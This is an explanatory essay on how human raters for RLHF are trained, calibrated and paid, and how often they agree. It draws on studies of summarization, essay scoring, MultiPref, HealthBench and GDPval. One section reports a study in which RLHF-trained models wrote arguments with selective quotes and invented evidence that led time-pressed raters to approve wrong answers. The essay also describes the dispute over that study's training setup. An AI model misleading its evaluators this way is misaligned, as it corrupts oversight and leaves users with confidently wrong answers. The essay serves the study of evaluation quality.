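OpenAI began working closely with its raters after an earlier project went wrong. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a model the company trained to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. The company instructed raters to reject summaries that added information, but did not mention copying. The trained model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Raters still preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles.

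The researchers concluded that raters were not judging the kind of quality the model was meant to learn. They suspected that some raters mainly checked for copying, which is quick to do. Ratings also went into training almost as soon as they arrived, so the data vendor sometimes identified a poor rater only after the reward model had been trained on that person's ratings.

On the Reddit task, raters chose the best of four summaries, so people choosing at random would agree 25% of the time. Two raters agreed 46% of the time and two researchers 61%, but a rater and a researcher agreed only 38% of the time. So the raters seemed to share a standard that the researchers did not. The evidence is weak because the 38% figure has a margin of 5 points and the pattern did not appear on another task, which asked for cheerful continuations of a story.

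For the next project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues changed the process. They first compared many summaries themselves, discussed disagreements with a few raters, and then wrote instructions for a larger group. New raters went through paid training on a shared set of comparisons. After some comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept the raters who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

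Training continued during the main collection. About 10–20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, and the team could show raters the cases they disagreed on. Raters could also ask questions in a chat room, attend office hours or discuss difficult cases on a video call. Before seeing the original post, raters wrote down what they understood from each summary, which exposed ambiguities that someone who had read the post might miss.

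The next table gives the agreement figures for choices between two summaries, where random choices would agree half the time.

| Who agreed | Comparisons | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A rater and a researcher | Summaries from one early model | 77% (±2) |
| Two researchers | Summaries from the same early model | 73% (±4) |
| A rater and a researcher | Estimate for all the training data | 73% (±3) |
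| Two raters | Training data | 72% |
| Two researchers | Hardest comparisons | About 65% |
| Two researchers | Easiest comparisons | About 80% |
| Two researchers | Cases they had discussed | About 95% |

On summaries from the early model, raters agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other; the 4-point difference is within the margin of error. Training may not be the only reason for this good result. The team had also started collecting ratings in large batches and dismissed the weakest raters, and it had no untrained group for comparison. OpenAI kept much of the approach for InstructGPT, for which Ouyang and colleagues again trained raters and answered their questions in a chat room.

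Stiennon and colleagues had raters mark on a nine-point scale how sure they were that one summary was better than another. For each rater, the team found the confidence level above which they expected the rater's choices to match the researchers' 80% of the time. A "7" from a cautious rater could therefore count as much as a "9" from a bold one.

To detect drift, the team included comparisons between an early model's summary and a human-written one in most batches. A change in how often raters preferred the human summary would have suggested that their standards had shifted, but the rate stayed roughly constant. The check could miss changes that affect both kinds of summary equally, such as a growing tolerance for clumsy sentences.

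### Severity and drift in essay scoring

Examiners have a similar problem, and testing organizations have studied it for decades. Some examiners are harsher than others, and Eckes (2009), in *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement*, introduces a family of statistical models that can take this into account. A common version gives the odds that a rater awards score *k* rather than the score just below it:

$$\ln\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta-\delta-\alpha-\tau_k$$

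Here θ is the writer's ability, δ is the difficulty of the task, α is the rater's severity, and τ_k is the difficulty of moving up to score *k* from the score below it. Suppose the terms other than severity add up to 0.5. When choosing between these two scores, a lenient rater with a severity of −0.5 gives the higher one 73% of the time, while a harsh rater with a severity of 0.5 gives it 50% of the time.

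A testing organization can use such estimates to adjust scores instead of retraining the raters. *Calibration of Essay Readers*, a report on an experiment during live scoring, suggests that statistical adjustment is a cost-effective alternative to having more people read each essay.

However, these models measure each rater's severity only relative to the other raters. If every rater becomes harsher by the same amount, the scores change just as they would if the essays had got worse. To tell the difference, the organization has to ask raters to rescore some old essays.

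Severity matters less in preference comparisons, because a rater who is equally hard on both responses still chooses the same one. Evidence on drift and retraining is more relevant to these comparisons. Wendler, Glazer and Cline (2019), in *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*, studied 46 experienced raters of essays from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. Each rater scored up to 630 essays on one of two types of prompt. The effect of calibration on the first day lasted at least three days of scoring, and the researchers concluded that daily sessions might be unnecessary. They also found signs that accuracy depended on the type of prompt.

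Drift over longer periods can be small too. The scoring company Measurement Inc. reports in *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* that mathematics scoring stayed fairly stable from one round of tests to the next, while scoring of short English answers became slightly harsher. Essay raters became slightly harsher on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The company estimates that the cumulative effect on students' final scores was less than one point, on tests with score ranges of 432–582 points.

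These results may not apply to AI developers' projects. The GRE raters were experienced and used an established rubric, whereas a developer may change its instructions during a project. The responses also change as the model improves. In OpenAI's 2019 project, an early version of the task asked for scores from 1 to 10, and the scores drifted as raters got used to the model's new output. Agreement can also fall over a long project because raters are tired, which another calibration session would not fix.

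### One standard or the rater's own view

A calibration session needs a reference answer, so the developer first has to decide whose standard the raters should apply. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive instructions, which impose one standard, from descriptive instructions, which ask for the rater's own view.

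For example, a user shares a short story and asks for feedback. Response A points out that the ending is too sudden and suggests a fix. Response B praises the dialogue and encourages the user to keep writing. Ten raters compare the two responses under each kind of instruction. The results are hypothetical.

| | Imposed standard | Rater's own view |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Prefer the response that identifies the most serious weakness and explains how to fix it. Ignore tone. | Choose the response you would rather receive if you had written the story. |
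| Votes | A: 9, B: 1 | A: 4, B: 6 |
| Likely meaning of the minority votes | A rater made a mistake or the instructions were unclear. | Some raters want different feedback. |
| Reward gap | A leads by 2.2 | B leads by 0.4 |

Both sets of ratings could be accurate. A developer could use the first to build a strict writing tutor and the second to learn what kind of feedback people like.

Röttger and colleagues tested the effect of instructions by having 60 crowd workers, in three groups of 20, label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group gave their personal opinions, another applied detailed criteria, and a control group got only a one-sentence definition of hate speech. The table includes Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement among more than two raters.

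| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed criteria | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The short definition made almost no difference, and raters who had only the definition tended to disagree about the same posts as those who gave their opinions. A developer whose only instruction is "choose the more helpful response" may therefore think it has set a standard when raters are mostly using their own. The group with detailed criteria agreed more, but part of this may be because it was the only group also told to ignore personal feelings.

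Detailed criteria would probably help less on ordinary posts. The researchers chose posts on which three earlier raters had split two to one, so there was more disagreement than usual to remove.

Detailed criteria are hard to write, and Röttger and colleagues note that even extensive ones leave gaps that raters fill with their own judgment. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that raters record which guideline they applied to each item. If two raters choose different responses for the same item and cite different guidelines, the developer knows it needs to say which guideline takes priority.

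Asking raters for their personal views has other drawbacks. A developer may need dozens or even hundreds of raters to represent a population's opinions on a single item, and careless answers become harder to tell from unusual opinions. Calibration sessions also have a smaller role when raters are asked to follow their own opinions, as they were in Meta's Community Alignment project. The organizer can explain the interface and the meaning of words, but giving a reference answer would defeat the purpose of asking for personal views.

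### Does higher agreement mean better data?

Raters can agree perfectly and still be wrong. For example, ten raters who don't bake might all choose the same wrong answer about sourdough. In the university lecture *Preference Annotation and RLHF in Practice*, Zhao (2026) therefore recommends checking for shared biases as well as running regular calibration tests.

A session can create such a bias by teaching raters the organizer's preferences. Suppose untrained raters choose the better response 75% of the time, with independent errors. The organizer chooses the better response in 80% of comparisons and the worse one in the other 20%, because it sounds more formal. After training, each rater matches the organizer 95% of the time.

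| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters agree | 63% | 91% |
| One rater is right | 75% | 77% |
| A majority of five is right | 90% | 80% |

After training, raters agree much more often and each becomes slightly more accurate, but their majority vote becomes less accurate. This happens because nearly all of them now make the organizer's mistakes, whereas before training they often outvoted each other's mistakes. In this example, training makes the majority vote more accurate only if the organizer is wrong on fewer than about 10% of comparisons.

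Training can also remove genuine disagreement. In the rug example, three raters liked the explanation about wool, but raters following the revised instructions must count it against the response. This improves the data if nearly all users want only the four steps, but if half of them would have liked the explanation, the developer loses the evidence that users differ.

The instructions for OpenAI's summarization project listed six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance, but gave no firm rules for trading one off against another. Raters were supposed to learn to make these trade-offs "through practice and feedback on our website", so they were learning partly from the researchers' choices, which outsiders cannot inspect and challenge as easily as a written rule.

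The researchers agreed with each other about 95% of the time on cases they had discussed, but this figure is hard to interpret for the same reason. One researcher may have pointed out an error the other had missed, or one may have given way. Stiennon and colleagues also found that excluding raters who agreed less with the researchers did not make the reward model more accurate. Excluding raters also reduces the amount of data, so this doesn't show that the excluded ratings were as good as the rest, but it is a reason not to treat agreement with the organizer as a measure of value.

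The usual reply is that some tasks have a standard raters must learn. A rater checking a proof needs to know what counts as a valid step, and one applying a company's content policy needs to know the policy. In these cases, a rater who moves closer to a sound reference has become better at the job. The summarization team could make a similar argument, since it defined a good summary by the researchers' own judgment.

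The objection also depends on untrained raters making independent errors, which they often don't. Training can remove shared errors as well as create them. Raters in the 2019 project, for example, seem to have shared a preference for copied text before anyone taught them the researchers' standard.

The reply is convincing for facts, calculations and written policies. It is much weaker for tone, length and style, unless the developer openly wants one house style. The summarization researchers themselves disagreed on about a quarter of the comparisons between the early model's summaries, so for many of those they had no single standard to teach.

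A developer can test what raters have learned by asking people outside the project to label some of the retest comparisons, using subject experts for factual questions and ordinary users for questions of taste. If raters' agreement with the organizer rises but their agreement with the outsiders does not, they have probably learned the organizer's preferences. The developer should also keep the answers raters gave before the discussion, since these are the last ones they gave independently.

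## Expert and crowd raters

Gold-standard questions, inspections and calibration sessions all require someone whose answers count as correct, and developers usually look for an expert. But "expert" has several meanings, and a person can fit one without fitting another.

### What "expert" can mean

Suppose a user asks whether they can drink grapefruit juice while taking simvastatin, a cholesterol drug. Response A says this is fine if they leave a few hours between the two. Response B advises against it. B is right, because the juice's effect on how the body breaks down the drug can last a day or more. The table lists four qualities a developer might want in someone rating this pair.

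| Quality | What it involves here | Someone who lacks it | How to check for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | Knowing that the effect lasts more than a few hours | A careful rater with no medical training, who finds A more helpful | Gold questions with answers from specialists |
| Rating skill | Applying the instructions in the same way to every pair | A pharmacist who marks B down for its stern tone, though the instructions say to ignore tone | Calibration sessions and repeated questions |
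| Diligence | Reading both responses to the end | A cardiologist who rates between appointments and reads only the opening lines | Attention checks and inspection |
| Authority to set the standard | Deciding whether a good response must also tell the user to call a pharmacist | The same cardiologist, if the company leaves this decision to its policy team | None, because the developer has to decide who has it |

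A medical degree is good evidence that a rater knows the domain, but weak evidence that they will rate carefully and no evidence that their ratings are authoritative. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three of the authors, including a senior professor who has led hundreds of workshops on the subject, each made 1,050 ratings of conversations. They disagreed often enough that they argue against treating expert ratings as ground truth. They recommend comparing how well a crowd or an AI model agrees with the experts to how well the experts agree with each other.

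### Four non-experts for one expert

Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, made the original case for using crowds. They paid MTurk workers to do five language tasks, collected ten answers per item, and compared them with existing expert labels. The 21,690 answers cost $25.82 in total.

In the most detailed comparison, workers read 100 news headlines and scored each for six emotions and for how positive or negative it was overall. The table shows how closely different raters' scores correlated with a group of experts' average scores.

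| Quality scored | One expert | One non-expert | Average of ten non-experts | Non-experts needed to match one expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 2 |
| Joy | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 7 |
| Surprise | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 9 |
| Fear | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | More than 10 |
| Average of all seven | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 4 |

A standard formula explains why averaging helps and where it stops helping. If each non-expert has a correlation of *r* with the experts' average and of ρ with each other non-expert, the average of *n* non-experts has a correlation with the experts of

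$$R_n = r\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}}$$

For the bottom row, *r* is 0.43, and the result for ten raters implies that ρ is about 0.32. The formula then predicts 0.62 for four raters, close to the 0.61 that Snow and colleagues found. As *n* grows, the correlation approaches a limit of *r*/√ρ, or about 0.76. The gap between this limit and a perfect correlation comes partly from noise in the experts' own average and partly from tendencies that the non-experts share with each other but not with the experts.

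Snow and colleagues also tried giving more weight to better workers. In the simplest version, a worker's vote has a weight of ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)), where *a* is the share of gold questions the worker gets right. A worker who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, one who is right 74% of the time gets 1.0, and one who guesses gets 0. A fuller version raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 percentage points on one task and 3.4 on another.

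The crowd even corrected the experts once. Workers read 177 passages and chose whether "president" in each meant the head of a company, of the United States or of another country. The majority differed from the expert label only once, on a passage about the Egyptian president visiting Libya, where the expert label was "head of a company" and nine of the ten workers disagreed.

However, the researchers deliberately chose tasks that non-experts could learn easily. Anyone who reads English can tell a head of state from a company president, but most people can't tell from reading a response whether its claim about a drug is true.

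### When a crowd cannot replace an expert

Pooling ratings removes independent errors but makes a shared error look more certain, as in the earlier majority-vote example. Many real batches contain questions that produce both kinds of error.

In this invented example, raters judge 100 medical comparisons. In 70 of them, the better response is the clearer one, and each crowd worker recognizes it 80% of the time. The other 30 depend on a fact like the one about grapefruit, and each worker is right 30% of the time because the false claim sounds reasonable. A specialist is right 85% of the time on both kinds.

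| Who rates | Clarity (70) | Facts (30) | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One crowd worker | 80% | 30% | 65% |
| Majority of five crowd workers | 94% | 16% | 71% |
| Majority of 25 crowd workers | Over 99.9% | 2% | 70% |
| One specialist | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Five crowd workers for clarity, a specialist for facts | 94% | 85% | 91% |

Increasing the panel from five workers to 25 doesn't improve the overall result, because the crowd becomes almost perfect on clarity but almost always wrong on the facts. The best result comes from giving the specialist the 30 comparisons that depend on facts and the crowd the rest. Those 30 are hard to identify, since a rater who doesn't know a fact may not realize that the comparison depends on it.

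A developer who wants a cheap substitute for an expert may now do better with an AI model than with a crowd, although models can share errors too. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared crowd workers and AI models with the human coders in 14 papers. Average agreement with the coders, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.33 for the models and 0.20 for the crowd, and the models came closer to the coders in 11 of the 14 papers. Each comparison used only 20 texts, so the results for single papers are rough, and labelling texts is a different task from comparing responses.

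### Why the raters of MultiPref disagreed

MultiPref is a public dataset of about 10,000 preference comparisons, for which crowd workers and "experts" rated the same responses. Each pair went to four people from a pool of 189 recruited through Prolific. Raters qualified as experts partly through their education, such as having a bachelor's or graduate degree, so an "expert" was not necessarily a specialist in the question's subject.

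In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked at why the raters disagreed. In about 39% of pairs, raters preferred different responses and at least one felt strongly. Weighted kappa was only 0.27. These figures combine all four raters, so they don't show whether the better-educated ones agreed more. The paper also covers HelpSteer2, a dataset rated by roughly 1,000 crowd workers in the United States. Raters were divided in this way on 24% of its pairs, and kappa was 0.39.

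The researchers read samples of the divisive pairs and sorted them by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair. The table shows the main causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| A vague request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
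| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Factual errors or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than mistakes. Their classifications agreed only moderately with one another, with kappas just under 0.6, so the percentages are approximate.

Domain knowledge would help most with the last row. In one HelpSteer2 example, a user asks for an algorithm to find a generator of the integers modulo *n*, and the response gives the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers instead. A mathematician would reject it at once, but someone with a history degree might not. Raters' degrees wouldn't help them decide whether an answer about giving a gold or silver necklace should be 53 words long or 356.

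Experts may matter for more than 14% or 24% of difficult pairs, because the analysis covers only pairs on which raters disagreed. It leaves out any pair where all four raters believed the same false claim.

### How often professionals agree

OpenAI published two large tests in 2025 that relied on professional raters. One of them, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), covers work in 44 occupations, from nursing to real estate. Raters from the relevant occupation compared finished pieces of work, such as reports or sets of slides, without being told whether a person or a model had produced each one. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

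Two professionals agreed 70.8% of the time. This measure gives half credit when one person calls a tie and the other picks a winner, so people choosing at random among the three answers would score 56%. The researchers also asked other experts to review work by OpenAI's GPT-5 that had lost to a human's. In about 23% of these reviews, the experts judged the model's work to be better.

Some of this disagreement is about taste, since the graders considered style and layout as well as accuracy. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's. Agreement may therefore fall as models improve, even if the raters don't get worse.

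The other test is HealthBench, in which physicians decide whether a response to a health question meets a written criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, reanalysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. In 22.5% of cases, the physicians who judged the same response by the same criterion disagreed. Since they said "met" 77% of the time overall, chance alone would produce about 65% agreement, and kappa comes to a little under 0.4. (HealthBench's own report puts agreement between physicians at 55% to 75%, probably because it calculated agreement differently.)

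Differences in how lenient physicians are overall account for only 2.4% of the variation in their judgments. Removing the votes of seven unusual physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points.

Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 81.8% of the variation to the individual case and conclude that disagreement is largely built into medical evaluation. But this 81.8% also includes differences between good and bad responses, which are not disagreement. Differences in leniency explain roughly 4% of the variation among physicians who judged the same case. This share is still small, so replacing the strictest and most lenient physicians would not resolve the disagreement.

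### Missing knowledge and differing judgment

Suppose a user asks whether their 70-year-old father should take aspirin every day, and two doctors prefer different responses. One may not know the current guidelines. The doctors may be imagining different patients, because the user never said whether the father has had a heart attack. Or they may know the same facts and imagine the same patient, but disagree about whether the benefit to the heart is worth the risk of bleeding.

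A developer can distinguish these cases by having both doctors rate the pair again after reading the guidelines, and once more after getting the missing details. Any remaining disagreement is probably a matter of professional judgment. More training won't resolve that, so the developer has to either record both views or give someone the authority to choose.

HealthBench provides some evidence about the role of missing details, because a separate group of physicians had labelled the type of uncertainty in many of its questions. Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of a disagreement by 2.55, which would raise a disagreement rate of 15% to 31%. Genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect, possibly because physicians who know the evidence is unsettled agree that a good response should say so.

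Developers could therefore avoid some disagreements by writing fuller questions. They might not avoid many, since Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Fuller questions would also make the test less realistic, because real users leave things out.

Experts who agree on one quality of a response may not agree on another. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts scored the same 60 emotional-support responses on three qualities. Their kappa was 0.80 for "soothe", 0.69 for "reframe" and 0.40 for "endorse", although the last figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64. Developers should therefore test their experts' reliability on each criterion.

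Experts can also be unreliable when they rate harm. In *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026), four board-certified physicians rated AI-written health summaries. The reliability of their average harm score was 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which implies only about 0.15 for a single physician. Reliability was slightly below zero for ratings of whether the reasoning was justifiable. The researchers think each physician applied a personal threshold, but reliability would also be low if nearly all the summaries were equally good.

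*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues that researchers should study expert disagreement instead of treating it only as a problem to remove from the data. This makes sense for the aspirin case when both doctors have the same facts, but less so when one of them hasn't read the guidelines.

### Professionals who write the criteria

A computer can often check code by running it, but it has no similar test for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so developers pay professionals to write rubrics, detailed lists of what a good answer should contain. 凤凰网's Chinese article *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) describes how some people write rubrics and others grade them, while others write ideal answers or invent requests that the current model fails.

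The market has grown quickly. Bianet reports that Mercor's annualized gross revenue reached about $2 billion by June 2026, up from $760 million four months earlier. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That is about $133 each per day, or a little over an hour's work at the average rate the company claims. If these figures are right, many of the professionals work only a little each day, so a developer has few answers by which to judge each of them.

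Writing a rubric requires different skills from choosing between two responses, and it gives the writer some authority to set the standard. Mistakes can also do more harm, because a gap in a rubric affects every response that the developer scores with it, while a wrong choice affects only one comparison. For instance, a rubric for the simvastatin question might require an answer to mention the interaction, use plain language and suggest asking a pharmacist. A response could meet all three requirements and still wrongly claim that the juice is safe if the patient drinks it a few hours apart from taking the drug.

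*When Rubrics Fail* (2026) looks for blind spots in rubrics by adding errors to medical answers and scoring both versions. If an error doesn't change the verdict on any criterion, both versions get the same score. The study also had three AI models from different companies apply the HealthBench rubrics, and their results varied, so scores from even a well-written rubric depend on who applies it.

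### What screening can establish

For GDPval, OpenAI required experts to have at least four years of experience in their occupation, and they averaged 14. Candidates also had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Fewer than 10% of those who applied to write tasks passed this screening. Bianet reports that Mercor claims to accept 1% to 2% of its applicants.

A low acceptance rate does not show that the people accepted are good at the work. Suppose a company accepts the top 1% of applicants on an interview score that has a correlation of only 0.1 with rating skill. If both are normally distributed, the average person accepted has more rating skill than about 61% of applicants. If the company instead accepts the top 10% on a test with a correlation of 0.5, the average person accepted has more skill than about 81% of applicants.

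Neither company has published such a correlation. The AI interviewers described earlier also count filler words and words per minute, and some applicants with doctorates say they failed for no apparent reason, according to Bianet. A job advertisement quoted by 凤凰网 sought an expert in young North American teenagers' humour who could explain jokes in clear, logical language. Being able to explain a joke does not show that an applicant can judge whether a 13-year-old would laugh at it.

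To find out whether a person can judge responses, a developer has to look at a sample of their judgments. A background check can only confirm that they worked as a nurse, for example, and a quiz can only confirm that they understood the instructions. Similarly, Patwardhan and colleagues chose reviewers for GDPval tasks mostly by promoting people who had already written consistently good tasks.

### Google's rule on skipping prompts

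Developers who have good expert raters still need to match questions to their expertise. In December 2024, TechCrunch reported that contractors rating responses from Google's Gemini model had received new instructions. The contractors, who worked for the Hitachi-owned outsourcing company GlobalLogic, had previously been told to skip a task if they lacked essential expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. According to Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area*, the new instructions included the line "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". A contractor with no scientific background could therefore have to rate an answer to a specialized question about cardiology.

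TechCrunch reported that Google's contractors were told to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked the relevant knowledge. Google replied that raters also give feedback on style, format and other factors, according to Digitpatrox's *Google's contractors told to evaluate Gemini responses outside their expertise*.

Google's reply has some merit. A person who knows nothing about cardiology can tell whether an answer is readable, and most users who ask about their heart are not cardiologists either. The old rule was also flawed because it relied on raters to recognize what they didn't know. A rater who is sure that a few hours' gap makes grapefruit juice safe will see no reason to skip the question.

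The new rule is much riskier if the rater has to give one overall verdict. A rater who can't check the facts will prefer a false answer if it seems clearer, and a note saying that the rater lacks the relevant knowledge helps only if someone reads it and discounts the rating. The reports cover only the instructions and don't show how Google used the notes or whether Gemini's answers got worse. It would be safer to have raters score clarity and accuracy separately, let them answer "I can't judge" on accuracy, and send those cases to a specialist.

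## Time pressure and fatigue

Even a rater who knows how to check whether grapefruit juice is safe with simvastatin needs a few minutes to do it. A short deadline can leave too little time for the check, and a pay scheme can give the rater a reason to skip it. Raters may also check less because they are tired late in a long session or bored after months of similar work. Developers need to know which of these is the cause, because a longer deadline won't help a rater who is bored.

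### What each cause should look like in the data

| Cause | Expected pattern | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | Errors cluster on long or difficult items from the first day, and many ratings arrive just before the limit. | A longer limit |
| Pay that rewards speed | Ratings arrive well before the limit, and long items take hardly more time than short ones. | Different pay |
| Tiredness within a session | Errors increase as the session goes on and fall again after a rest. | Breaks or shorter sessions |
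| Loss of care over months | Errors increase from week to week, and a night's sleep makes no difference. | A change of work, or retraining |

These patterns are easy to miss if the group of raters changes. Suppose 50 raters start the day at 90% accuracy and another 50 at 80%, an average of 85%. Four hours later, everyone's accuracy has fallen by 4 points, but 40 of the weaker raters have gone home. The remaining 60 average 84.3%, so the developer sees a drop of less than a point. The developer should compare each rater with their own earlier work and randomize the order of items, so that an easy first batch isn't mistaken for careful rating.

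### Three minutes to check a long passage

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how well people judge a model's answers under a time limit. In one task, 35 people hired through the freelance site Upwork had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, which they could consult. The model had picked one of two possible answers and argued for it. In the other task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on tests they wrote themselves.

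The raters judged a model's outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. For the passages, the researchers tried two reward models, one built for this task and a general one based on users' choices between chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests.

RLHF barely changed how often the model was correct, but raters approved its outputs more often. The last column of the table gives the share of wrong outputs that raters approved (the false-positive rate), counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

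| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, raters did worse than chance. Random clicking could not produce that result, so something in the trained model's arguments must have pushed raters towards the wrong verdict. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the setting, so the effect was not limited to a gullible few.

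The raters did not put in less effort after RLHF. Those judging passages used their full three minutes for both versions of the model, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (an average of 558 seconds, compared with 540 before training). The pay rewarded accuracy rather than speed, since a correct verdict on a passage earned $3 and a wrong one $1.50.

Raters had only three minutes, and the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,800 words, which take about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. A rater could read at most a fifth of an average passage, and less after reading the model's argument. Some of the wrong arguments quoted the passage selectively, and others contained invented evidence.

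Wen and colleagues did not compare different time limits, so their study can't show how many of these errors the limit caused. The answer key came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit, which suggests that readers with enough time can answer the questions. But those people did not have a model arguing for the wrong answer.

### A dispute over the training setup

Other researchers later re-ran part of the training code and argued that much of the effect came from flaws in the setup. During training, the code cut each passage to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length, so the model usually lacked the information needed to determine the right answer. The reward model received only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage. When the researchers repeated this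 training, the model learned to pick the same letter about 98% of the time.

The critics then gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer model that could handle longer text, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose along with the reward. When they shortened the passages again in the new setup, accuracy was much lower but still did not fall as the reward rose. The shortened passages therefore can't be the whole explanation. The critics tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the experiment with human raters.

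The original team replied that shortening texts is common in training software and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones. They also said they had withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who lack the time to check a long article. This is a fair description of some rating work, but the raters in their own experiment had the passage and could look up a quotation, which the reward model could not do.

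The critique considerably weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. It matters less for judging the effects of time pressure, because the raters approved 41% to 47% of the wrong answers about passages before the disputed training began.

### Why rushed raters make the same mistakes

A shorter time limit reduces the time for fact-checking and rating much more than the time for reading. In a Guardian report reproduced in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), a rater for Google's Gemini said that her timer fell from 30 minutes per task to 15. She had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each. If a task contains two such responses, reading them takes about four minutes, so the time left for fact-checking and rating falls from 26 minutes to 11, a cut of 58%.

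A rater who has no time to look up a fact can instead judge a response by how well it is written, and raters who take this shortcut tend to make the same errors.

In this invented example, raters choose between a response that is correct but clumsy and one that is well written but wrong. Raters who look up the fact always choose the correct response. With enough time, 70% of raters look it up, but only 20% do under a short time limit. The table compares two ways the other raters might choose. They might pick at random, or they might judge by the writing, in which case 80% of them choose the wrong response.

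| Situation | One rater is wrong | A majority of five is wrong | A majority of 25 is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough time, others go by the writing | 24% | 9% | Under 1% |
| Short limit, others toss a coin | 40% | 32% | 15% |
| Short limit, others go by the writing | 64% | 75% | 93% |

If rushed raters guess, hiring more of them helps. If they go by the writing, hiring more makes the shared error worse.

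Gold-standard questions can miss raters who are short of time and judge only by the writing, because these raters will still answer correctly when the correct response is also the better written one. A developer can check whether its time limit is too short by including gold questions in which the wrong response is better written, and giving raters the usual time to answer them.

### Timers and pay in commercial projects

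Raters for Bard, Gemini's predecessor, already faced short time limits, sometimes as little as three minutes per response, according to a Bloomberg investigation described in Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*.

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, presents a 2025 survey of 160 US data workers. AWU-CWA is a union for workers at Google's parent company and its contractors, and TechEquity is an advocacy group. Of those surveyed, 69% had to meet an estimated time for each task, and more than half of this group said the estimates were often too short for accurate work. More than 60% at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on because of the estimates, and 33% did so every week.

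Skipping can affect the data even if every remaining rating is honest. If careful raters skip a long comparison because they know they can't finish it in five minutes, most of its ratings will come from people willing to decide without reading everything.

Projects also differ in how they pay raters who run out of time. One worker told the survey team that the vendor Telus paid only for the estimated time, so ten minutes' work on a five-minute task earned five minutes' pay. At the survey's median wage of $15 an hour, that rater would earn $7.50 an hour. A former worker for the platform Outlier described tasks that expired after an hour and then paid nothing.

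These rules encourage different shortcuts. If paid time stops at five minutes, raters have a reason to rush long tasks but not short ones. A rater who loses everything after an hour has a reason to submit any answer in the last minute. A fixed price per task rewards speed on every task. The Nation points out that it also hides how long the work takes, since a $50 assignment might take six hours or 16.

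A shortage of tasks can also reward speed, because a rater who finishes quickly has a better chance of getting the next one. The anonymous contractor interviewed by Bianet said that after her project took on more people, other workers claimed new tasks within seconds. Her paid work fell from 20 hours a week to three hours over her final two weeks.

Raters' testimony is good evidence about the timers, pay rules and instructions they see every day, which companies rarely publish, but it is weaker evidence about how common these conditions are. The survey spread through social media and worker networks, where people with complaints may have been more likely to respond, and a union that campaigns for better conditions helped run it.

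Raters' testimony also can't show how many ratings were wrong. A rater may complain about a five-minute limit and still make good choices, or feel comfortable with it and miss errors. In the passage experiment, raters approved more wrong answers with complete confidence after the model was trained with RLHF.

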